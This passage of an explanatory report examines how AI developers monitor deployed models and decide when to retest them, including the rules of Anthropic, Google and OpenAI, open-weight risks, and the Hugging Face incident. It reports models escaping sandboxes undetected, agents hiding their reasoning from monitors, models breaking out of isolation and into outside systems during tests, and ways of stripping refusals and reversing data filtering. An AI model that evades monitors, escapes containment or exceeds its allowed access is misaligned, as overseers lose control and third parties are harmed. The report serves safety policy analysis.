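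Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model take these actions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original record, the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. They showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

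Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, released with users' consent. Its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is little help in predicting how a coding agent will behave over several hours.

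Even with private data, the simulation can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one, which is least likely when the new model has new abilities.

### What monitoring misses

A model can have a dangerous ability that doesn't show up in its usage logs, because perhaps nobody has tried to use it, or the model refused when someone did. An attacker who later gets past the refusal may be the first to find out what the model can do.

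When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, the developer gets no logs. The same is true of versions trained to stop refusing requests. The developer may learn about misuse from the police, researchers or the news, but it can't count the cases or block the user.

An analysis may cover only part of the traffic, even on the developer's own service. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations. Someone planning a crime could easily use one of the excluded routes, and many businesses run their agents through the API.

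Much harm happens outside the conversation. A chatbot's answer about chest pain may look reasonable to a reviewer, but the user may stay at home after reading it instead of going to hospital. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like monitoring to follow health outcomes eventually, but different organisations hold the necessary data and privacy rules limit combining it. They also consider complaints and reports of serious events insufficient, because a patient may never connect a bad outcome with a chatbot's answer. Developers need other people to tell them about such harm, which is one purpose of the incident reports that some laws require.

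Finally, models are getting better at avoiding detection. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one simulation, the monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox, an isolated test environment, without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

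Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a different weakness. According to the same report, OpenAI found that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Real traffic can therefore share a problem with artificial tests, because a model may also respond to being monitored.

### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and businesses give them confidential documents. Monitoring means that software, and sometimes a person, examines this material.

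OpenAI's deployment simulation is one published attempt to study real use while limiting that exposure. The company used only conversations from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve models. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis, another model graded the replies, and OpenAI published only totals and comparisons. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because a conversation about a rare disease in a small town can identify someone even if it doesn't include a name.

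Each protection also makes the results less informative. Leaving out people who did not consent may make the sample unrepresentative, since those with the most sensitive questions may be the most likely to refuse. Removing account identifiers makes it hard to link one person's conversations, so an attacker who splits a plan into harmless-looking pieces is harder to notice. Because developers generally can't share private conversations, outside researchers can't check their counts.

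How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on its purpose. To measure how often a model flatters users or invents facts, a developer needs only a random sample of conversations without names, and can delete them after counting the failures, so keeping every conversation is hard to justify. Stopping someone who is using a model to attack a hospital requires scanning all the traffic as it arrives and knowing which account to block. This is much more intrusive, and it is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and human reviewers see only the few conversations that several layers of software have flagged.

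### Which questions monitoring answers better

Monitoring is better than re-evaluation at measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use, because it draws on the real mix of users and requests. It can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and it shows whether a fix that worked in the laboratory also works for users. Unlike re-evaluation, it can also catch a particular person misusing a model. For common failures that do limited harm each time, such as flattery or made-up facts, a developer will usually learn more from a good sample of traffic than from rerunning its old tests.

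Re-evaluation is better than monitoring real use at finding out what a model could do for a determined attacker. Testers can try to bring out the model's full ability in isolation, before anyone attempts a dangerous task for real. They can also do this with open-weight models, whose use the developer can't monitor.

Re-evaluation is less reliable for predicting how a model will behave when left to itself, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Deployment simulation helps with common misbehaviour, but for behaviour that is both rare and severe, developers still depend on tests that look artificial and monitors that a capable model may evade. OpenAI therefore combines several methods, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, deployment simulation, and audits in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

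## When a released model should be tested again

Developers can't rerun their most demanding tests every week, so they need a rule for when to test a released model again. Common triggers are a scheduled date, a change to the system, a measured gain in ability, or an incident. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each combine several of these triggers and largely decide for themselves whether one applies.

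### The four rules

A calendar rule sets a date for the next test, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Scheduled tests can therefore detect slow improvements from outside the company, such as better scaffolds and cheaper tokens. But they can miss faults that begin and end between tests. If a fault lasts one month and tests are six months apart, the chance of catching it is only about one in six. Scheduled testing also costs as much for a model that has hardly changed as for one that has changed a lot.

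A change rule requires the developer to test an updated system before users receive it. This is a good time to find a problem because the developer can still hold the update back. But the rule works only if the developer knows about the change and considers it important enough to count. It also doesn't cover improvements that users make themselves.

Under a rule based on measured gains, the developer runs a cheap test often and runs the full set only when the score on the cheap test has risen by a set amount. Any cause of improvement can trigger the full set, as long as the cheap test includes it. It is hard to find a cheap test whose score closely tracks the dangerous ability. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment with gpt-oss, for example, removing refusals raised a biology score but left general ability intact, so a general benchmark would not have triggered the full set.

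OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra's hacking ability within days of seeing the jump in test results, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model further. Astra was still unreleased, but a developer could take the same steps when an update to a public model scores unexpectedly well.

An incident rule calls for new tests after a harm or a near miss. It can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. But the new tests always come after the event, and the rule works only if someone traces the event back to the model.

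The rules would have performed very differently in four cases:

| Case | Test every six months | Test after a change | Test after a measured gain | Test after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update made GPT-4o sycophantic | Probably too late | In time, but the existing tests did not measure sycophancy | Unlikely to apply | Yes, after users complained |
| Infrastructure bugs worsened Claude's answers for weeks | Only by luck | Only if the rule covered routing and hardware | No, because quality fell | Yes, once complaints formed a pattern |
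| A later version of Mythos Preview did better at simulated attacks | Up to six months late | Yes | Yes | No, because there was no incident |
| Falling prices let users spend more tokens on a task | Yes, if testers also raise the budget | No | Yes, if testers also raise the budget | Only after misuse |

Two of these cases also depend on the content of the test. A developer that reran last year's tests with last year's token budget would not see the effect of cheaper tokens, however often it repeated them.

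### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic relies mainly on a regular schedule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research fully autonomously.

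For every model in the report, Anthropic must present the model's test results, describe the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also discuss any notable departures from the safeguards it described last time. This keeps older models under review after attention has moved to newer ones.

A risk report does not necessarily involve testing a model again, though. The policy requires evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour but doesn't require new tests, and it lets Anthropic analyse similar models together. Anthropic could meet the requirement for an older model by reconsidering its original results. That may be enough if little has changed, but it would not show what the model can do with a better scaffold.

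Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models by carrying out sabotage or automating AI research. In the second situation, Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

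An update that triggers neither analysis could go without a public assessment for about seven months. Suppose Anthropic changes a model on 2 June, then publishes a report on 1 July that covers its models as they stood on 1 June. If the next report appears on 1 January, it will be the first required to cover the change.

The comparison with all previously analysed models creates another gap. If an update made an older model much better at hacking but still weaker than Anthropic's best model, the update would not require a separate analysis. This is reasonable if the older model has equally strong safeguards, because the analysis of the stronger model then covers the danger. If its safeguards are weaker, the older model could be easier to misuse than the stronger one.

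Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 the company changed the rule to require them after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power used in training with how efficiently the developer uses it, so three times the computing power used three times as efficiently counts as a ninefold increase.

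In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the shorter, three-month interval pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late, which gave the teams time to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk from these lapses was minimal.

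The three-month rule therefore lowered the quality of testing as well as costing money. A hurried test is more likely to miss an ability, and repeated hurried tests can miss the same one every time. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it introduced the risk reports, and the current version sets no fixed interval for the tests themselves.

### Google's rules

Google relies mainly on changes and measured gains. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company fully assesses a new frontier model's dangerous abilities before its first release outside Google, with a possible exception for small, low-risk releases. For a later version of the same model, it first decides whether it has made a "substantial modification". That requires both of the following:

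1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

Google usually checks for the first condition after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It looks at general benchmarks and characteristics such as the model's size and the kinds of input it handles. It may also run a shorter version of its tests for dangerous abilities. If both conditions hold, Google runs another full assessment.

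Comparing each new version with the last one that was fully assessed prevents a series of small updates from going unnoticed. Suppose a developer retests after any gain of more than 5 points and releases five updates that each add 4 points. If it compared each update only with the one before, it would never retest, even though the model had gained 20 points in total. Compared with the last fully tested version, the second update is a gain of 8 points, so the developer would retest then.

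The two conditions concern what a model can do, so they don't cover a version that only refuses less often. Fine-tuning can have this effect, as it did on the clinical assistant in the *SafeTune* study. Google could still catch this, since it may revise its assessment of a model's safeguards after monitoring or an incident, but by then the model is already in use.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the ability levels it considers critical, to warn the company that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing safety margin.

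When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop a release. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan can include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test has become too easy to be a useful warning. But because the company can change a threshold after its model has crossed it, outsiders would need the reasons and the test results to judge whether the change was justified.

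### OpenAI's rules

One of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework*, governs the company's own decisions about severe risks. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025 and was still using it on 1 September 2026 to classify Astra. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published with that revision, OpenAI noted that its models now improve without major new training runs and that its automated tests have to keep up.

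Retesting rules also appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets laws in California and the European Union. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassess the risk and update its published report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It gives three examples of such grounds: further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

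OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

Waiting for a more capable model can avoid duplicated work, but the old model may remain available after the new one arrives. The exception for unchanged capabilities is harder to apply, because OpenAI can't be sure they are unchanged without testing the model. If the six-month check looked only at the weights, the company might conclude that nothing had changed even though users with better scaffolds could do more with the model.

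Lighter tests could fill part of this gap. OpenAI says it may run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. These tests can show whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report, but the framework does not require OpenAI to run them at any particular time.

OpenAI also commits to recording why it accepts a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. These conditions could be used to decide when to retest that model. For example, if OpenAI had accepted a risk partly because the model could not complete a certain kind of attack in under 30 million tokens, cheaper tokens or a better scaffold would be a clear reason to repeat that test.

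The rules are likely to change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to connect its safeguards during training with those after release. News coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described this as a rewrite. Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident had both shown OpenAI that a model can be dangerous during training and testing, so a rule that starts at release would miss part of the risk.

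### Calculating the next test date

None of the three companies gives a formula for the time between tests. A simple one needs only four numbers: the model's current score, the score judged dangerous, the expected gain per month, and the time the developer needs to respond.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the danger level is 75, and the score that users could achieve rises by 3 points a month. The developer needs one month to strengthen its safeguards. The next result is then due within:

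(75 − 60) / 3 − 1 = 4 months

The model would reach the danger level after five months. A result at four months, when the score should be about 72, leaves one month to respond. If the test takes three weeks, the developer has to start it three weeks before the four-month mark.

Uncertainty about any of these numbers shortens the safe interval. The score of 60 is partly due to chance. If it comes from 400 independent tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 64%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. Users might also have a scaffold that adds 6 points, or progress might be faster than expected.

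| Assumption | Calculation | Next result due within |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | (75 − 60) / 3 − 1 | 4 months |
| True score is 64 | (75 − 64) / 3 − 1 | 2.7 months |
| Users' scaffold adds 6 points | (75 − 66) / 3 − 1 | 2 months |
| Gain is 5 points a month | (75 − 60) / 5 − 1 | 2 months |
| All three together | (75 − 70) / 5 − 1 | 0 months |

In the last row, the developer has no time to wait for another test and should start strengthening its safeguards at once. All three assumptions would hold together only by bad luck, so a developer that always planned for that case would often act too early. How cautious it should be depends on how much worse a late response would be than an unnecessary one.

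A larger test can delay the date of the next one. With 100 tasks instead of 400, the upper limit on the true score would be about 68, and the next result would be due within 1.3 months instead of 2.7. Better elicitation, by contrast, may raise the score and bring the next date forward, but it also makes an unpleasant surprise less likely.

The developer can update the calculation after each test. If the score has risen only to 66 after three months, the model has gained 2 points a month instead of 3. The next result is then due within (75 − 66) / 2 − 1 = 3.5 months.

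The same reasoning can set an alert threshold when the testing interval is already fixed. The threshold should be below the danger level by the total gain expected before the next test and during the response. This gives 75 − 3 × (6 + 1) = 54 for tests every six months and 75 − 3 × (3 + 1) = 63 for tests every three months. A model that scores 60 is therefore above the first threshold but below the second.

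The monthly gain is the hardest number to estimate. In the earlier illustration of falling token prices, a model gained 4 points every six months. If falling prices were the only source of improvement, the next result would not be due for about 21 months. Better scaffolds and further training could raise scores much faster, but SaferAI found too little data to estimate how these improvements accumulate. A developer will usually have to start with a cautious guess and correct it using its own results.

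The formula also assumes steady progress. If the developer released an update worth 10 points after two months, the score would jump from 66 to 76, and the model would pass the danger level two months before the planned test. Besides testing on a schedule, the developer therefore needs to test large updates before releasing them.

### Changes agreed in advance

A rule for retesting a released model has to specify which changes require a new test. A developer might postpone useful fixes if every edit to the model's instructions required a full assessment. But a rule that covered only new training would allow the developer to add a powerful tool without testing the result.

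American medical-device law offers one way to decide when a changed model should be tested again. A company that makes a significant change to an approved device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This suits devices that change rarely, but it is slow for software that its maker wants to improve with new data. In December 2022, Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make.

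The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for changing a device that uses AI describe each intended change, set out a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol includes the results that the changed device must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan and the maker follows it, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process.

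For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and agree with the FDA on the number of test images and the lowest acceptable accuracy. If the retrained program meets the standard, the maker can release it. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again.

A developer of general-purpose AI could write a similar plan. It might allow small edits to the model's instructions after a brief test, as long as the refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by no more than 1 percentage point from the last full assessment. A new round of training, or a new tool that lets the model run code, would require a full assessment. The developer would set these limits before testing an update, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

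The comparison with medical devices has limits. The stroke program has one purpose and a fairly clear measure of success, while a chatbot has many uses, and an edit that is harmless in one may matter in another. The short test before GPT-4o's update would have needed a limit on sycophancy, which OpenAI was not measuring. The FDA also reviews the plan and can refuse it, whereas a developer decides how strictly to follow its own voluntary plan. Neither kind of plan can require users to report that they have written a better scaffold.

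### Gaps in the current rules

Rules that tie retesting to training or releases don't account for what users do with an unchanged model. Google partly allows for this by testing with scaffolds and computing budgets meant to represent the systems people are likely to build. But this is a forecast, and Google's rule for later versions doesn't require a new check if the forecast is too low. Of the three companies' rules, Anthropic's, which calls for regular reports, provides the clearest occasion to look again at an unchanged public model, though Anthropic would learn little without running new tests.

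A developer could cover some of this gap cheaply by running a small set of dangerous-ability tasks on its public models every month, with the best scaffold available and the largest budget it could afford. A clear rise in scores would trigger the full tests. The set would have to be large enough to distinguish a real rise from chance, and Liu and Han's results suggest that 45 tasks would be too few to detect any but a very large rise.

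Developers also decide what counts as an important change. The triggers for retesting use words such as "significantly", "materially" and "substantial" without giving numbers. A strict reading can delay a product the company is waiting to release, or oblige the company to publish an unwelcome finding. An outside reviewer can challenge a company's judgement, as METR did when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, but usually only after the company has made it.

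Specific numbers would make the rules easier to enforce, but they can be wrong. Anthropic's earlier policy included a sixfold safety margin in effective compute and a requirement to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic dropped both in 2024 because specific methods can become outdated and the science was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. It had also found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. A sensible compromise would be for a company to publish a provisional number and explain every departure from it, so that outsiders could see when the company had used its discretion.

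Developers can misjudge a model even when they have no wish to avoid testing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a precaution depends on a model's estimated ability, it will be missing when the estimate is too low. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves less to individual judgement, though OpenAI still has to decide which models are that capable.

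Reusing the same test creates a different problem, because developers can come to optimise for it, even unintentionally. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would refuse 90% of dangerous requests in the long run. It tests each on 400 prompts and releases the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent, that version will typically score about 93% by chance alone. On new prompts it would fall back to about 90%, because the team selected it partly for luck. If the team also trains the model on failures from the test, the score can rise much further without a similar improvement in use.

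Developers can reduce this effect by keeping some tasks away from the people who train the model, and by replacing tasks that have leaked or become too easy. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, partly because its most accurate ones changed so often. But a new set of tasks makes results harder to compare. If a model scores 60 on the old set and 66 on the new one, the new tasks may be easier. Before retiring the old set, the developer can run both sets once on the same version of the model. This shows how much of the difference comes from the tasks, so the developer can keep estimating the monthly gain.

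## When testing after release comes too late

Retesting a released model protects people only if its developer can still act on a bad result. The developer usually can if it runs the model on its own servers, but mostly can't once it has published the weights. Some dangers also arise before a model is released.

### What a developer can do after a failed test

Suppose a retest shows that a public model can now carry out a cyberattack it failed to complete before release. The developer has four main options.

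| Response | When it works well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | A recent update caused the problem | The earlier version may have the same ability |
| Restrict access | Only a few customers need the ability | Attackers can pose as legitimate customers |
| Add safeguards | A filter can recognise the dangerous requests | The filter also blocks some legitimate work |
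| Withdraw the model | Nothing milder is enough | Customers lose a service they depend on |

A rollback can be quick. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it had a sound version to return to. If cheaper tokens or a better scaffold have made the model more dangerous, a rollback achieves nothing, because the weights haven't changed since release.

New safeguards can hinder people defending against attacks. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security team first tried to respond with a model from a leading American developer. Its restrictions on hacking got in the way, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). A developer that tightens its filters after a failed test may therefore hold back defenders who follow its rules, while attackers switch to another model.

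Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more customers depend on it. A hospital that had built its appointment system around the model would need to choose a replacement, rewrite its instructions and repeat its own tests while patients waited. The developer could give several weeks' notice, but the danger found in testing would continue during that time. The developer may therefore be tempted to choose a milder response or look for reasons to doubt the test. Keeping an older, safer model ready as a substitute would make withdrawal easier.

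Even withdrawing a model quickly can't recover stolen data or take back instructions that someone has already copied. Withdrawal may also help for only a limited time. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Why open weights remove most of these options

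When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't close their accounts or filter their traffic. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Removing the official download doesn't delete existing copies. The developer can still close its hosted service, but this mainly affects ordinary customers, since an attacker can keep using a private copy.

Retesting an open-weight model is still useful. If the result is bad, software companies can be warned to fix their products sooner, and the developer can take it into account before publishing its next model. But by then the developer can't control the copies that people already have, so any protection has to be in the weights before release and be hard to remove.

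### How long removed knowledge stays removed

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried to build in such protection before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. It kept the model's general programming skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

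Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model therefore gained 47.7 points over K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points gained without the removal.

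The removal did make a difference by Moonshot's own standard. It put the released version behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test and which the unrestricted version would have beaten. But this standard doesn't limit how dangerous an open model may become, because whenever another developer publishes a more capable model, Moonshot could publish one almost as capable.

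The removal may also have come late in the model's training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the two share the same base. If so, the removal could keep K3.1 Pro from learning more about hacking, but it could not erase what K3 had learned in its main training run. K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks when the American and British government testers examined it, according to NIST.

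To test whether removing an ability from a model lasts, researchers fine-tune the model on the missing material and measure how much training it takes to restore the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with language models whose developers had filtered material related to biological threats out of the main training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the ability either, although it weakened two kinds of safeguard that the researchers had added after training.

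Filtering proved much less durable in protein language models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but performed about as well as before on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models and cost more to reverse, but someone with the missing sequences could restore the lost performance of even the largest model with about $80 worth of computing time.

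AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes justified publishing weights by pointing to filtering. The $80 result shows why that justification needs testing on the particular model.

Active suppression may last longer than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone.

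None of these experiments shows how much training would restore K3.1 Pro's missing 9.5 points. The model has about 3 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the largest protein model in the study, so fine-tuning it requires far more hardware. But hacking relies heavily on programming skills, which Moonshot kept, and an attacker could train the model on publicly known flaws. The removal is more likely to delay a well-equipped attacker than to stop one.

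The decision to release open weights should therefore depend on the model's score after the kind of fine-tuning an attacker might do, as well as its score on the day of release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before publishing it. Developers can also offer the model through their own service before releasing the weights. Moonshot did so on 23 October 2026 and scheduled the weights for 4 November at the latest, which left it up to 12 days to withdraw the model. A longer interval would give outside testers more time to find problems before the weights are out.

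### An illustration of the difference in expected loss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release gate has a 5% chance of missing a danger that would cause one unit of harm for each day the model is in use. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the total harm the danger would cause.

| Case | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, withdrawn after 20 days | 0.05 × 20 | 1 |
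| Hosted model, withdrawn after six months | 0.05 × 183 | About 9 |
| Open weights, in use for three years | 0.05 × 1,095 | About 55 |
| Open weights, with a 0.09% chance of a missed danger | 0.0009 × 1,095 | About 1 |

With the same gate, the expected loss from open weights is about 55 times that of the hosted model withdrawn after 20 days. To match the hosted model's expected loss, the developer would have to reduce the chance of missing a danger from 5% to about 0.09%. Few tests of dangerous ability are precise enough to show that the chance is that low, so the developer would also need other evidence, such as a wide safety margin.

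The example also shows how much extra testing is worth. Suppose another month of tests would halve the chance of a missed danger, from 5% to 2.5%. This would save 0.5 units for the hosted model and about 27 for the open one. If the extra tests and the delay cost the equivalent of 5 units, they would be worthwhile only for the open model.

This conclusion assumes that harm builds up day by day. If the missed danger instead caused 1,000 units of harm on the first day, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for both models, because withdrawal would come too late. A hosted model that might help someone start an epidemic therefore has to pass a pre-release test about as strict as the one for an open-weights model.

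The estimate should also exclude harm that would have happened without the release. If people can already download an equally capable model, a new one might add only a tenth of a unit of harm a day, and the expected loss over three years would fall to about 5.5 units.

The benefits of open weights also count, and they too can last for years. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. In the original example, a benefit of 0.05 units a day over three years would roughly cancel the expected loss of 55. A strict gate is therefore different from a ban on open weights, although it would delay some useful models.

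### Repairs are easiest before release

Before release, a developer can change or abandon a model without disrupting customers or having to track down copies. OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra at this stage, after tests by SecureBio. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

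Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the public would probably have been protected even without the correction. The early tests found a weakness in the second layer of defence, which matters if an attacker gets past the first. Monitoring real traffic might have missed this weakness for months, because the filters would have stopped the requests before the model answered them.

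### Dangers that arise before release

METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that even testing a model at release can be too late. Testing just before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, because the main danger is to the people who use it. METR compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which can endanger the public long before anyone uses them.

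One danger is that someone could steal the weights, or the methods for making a similar model, and use them without the developer's safeguards. Employees could also misuse a model that the public doesn't know exists. Finally, the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, during training or internal use. For example, it might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers.

A company can end some of these dangers more easily than others. Closing public access stops misuse by customers, and ending internal use stops misuse by employees. But thieves can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore thinks that training a model is much harder to reverse than releasing it through a hosted service.

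METR called for companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models they could not handle safely. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted better security, internal monitoring, public disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. It still thought tests before release were probably necessary.

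A half-trained model may fail tasks that the finished one can do, as METR's experiment with GPT-4 suggested, so a reassuring result early in development can't replace a test of the finished model.

### The Hugging Face incident and its aftermath

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities on its own systems. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They were mostly looking for answers to their test tasks. No person had directed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

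The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release gate, however strict, would have applied to it. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Its technical report found that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A security alert led to a wider investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first access. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it publicly.

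The incident is strong evidence for one part of METR's argument, that a model can cause harm outside the company before release. It did not involve stolen weights or an employee misusing a model, so it provides little evidence about how likely those dangers are. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents, in which models accessed real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

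OpenAI could shut down the prototype without disrupting any customers. It deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update on 28 July. Making the rest of its research safer was more disruptive. In August, OpenAI described several changes:

- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones.
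- It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, so that one break-in would not by itself give a model access to the internet or other internal networks.
- It expanded monitoring, at an estimated cost of about 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored.
- It told staff to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

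Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were a response to both the Hugging Face incident and its findings about Astra, which was not involved in the incident.

The 30-minute rule could greatly shorten the response to an incident like the one in July, but only if the monitors detect it. The rule also relies on staff to stop valuable work when they are unsure.

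The incident also showed that testing can be dangerous. Removing a model's refusals and giving it powerful tools makes a test more informative but an escape more harmful. In one of AISI's own hacking tests, agents acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testing earlier therefore requires secure facilities earlier.

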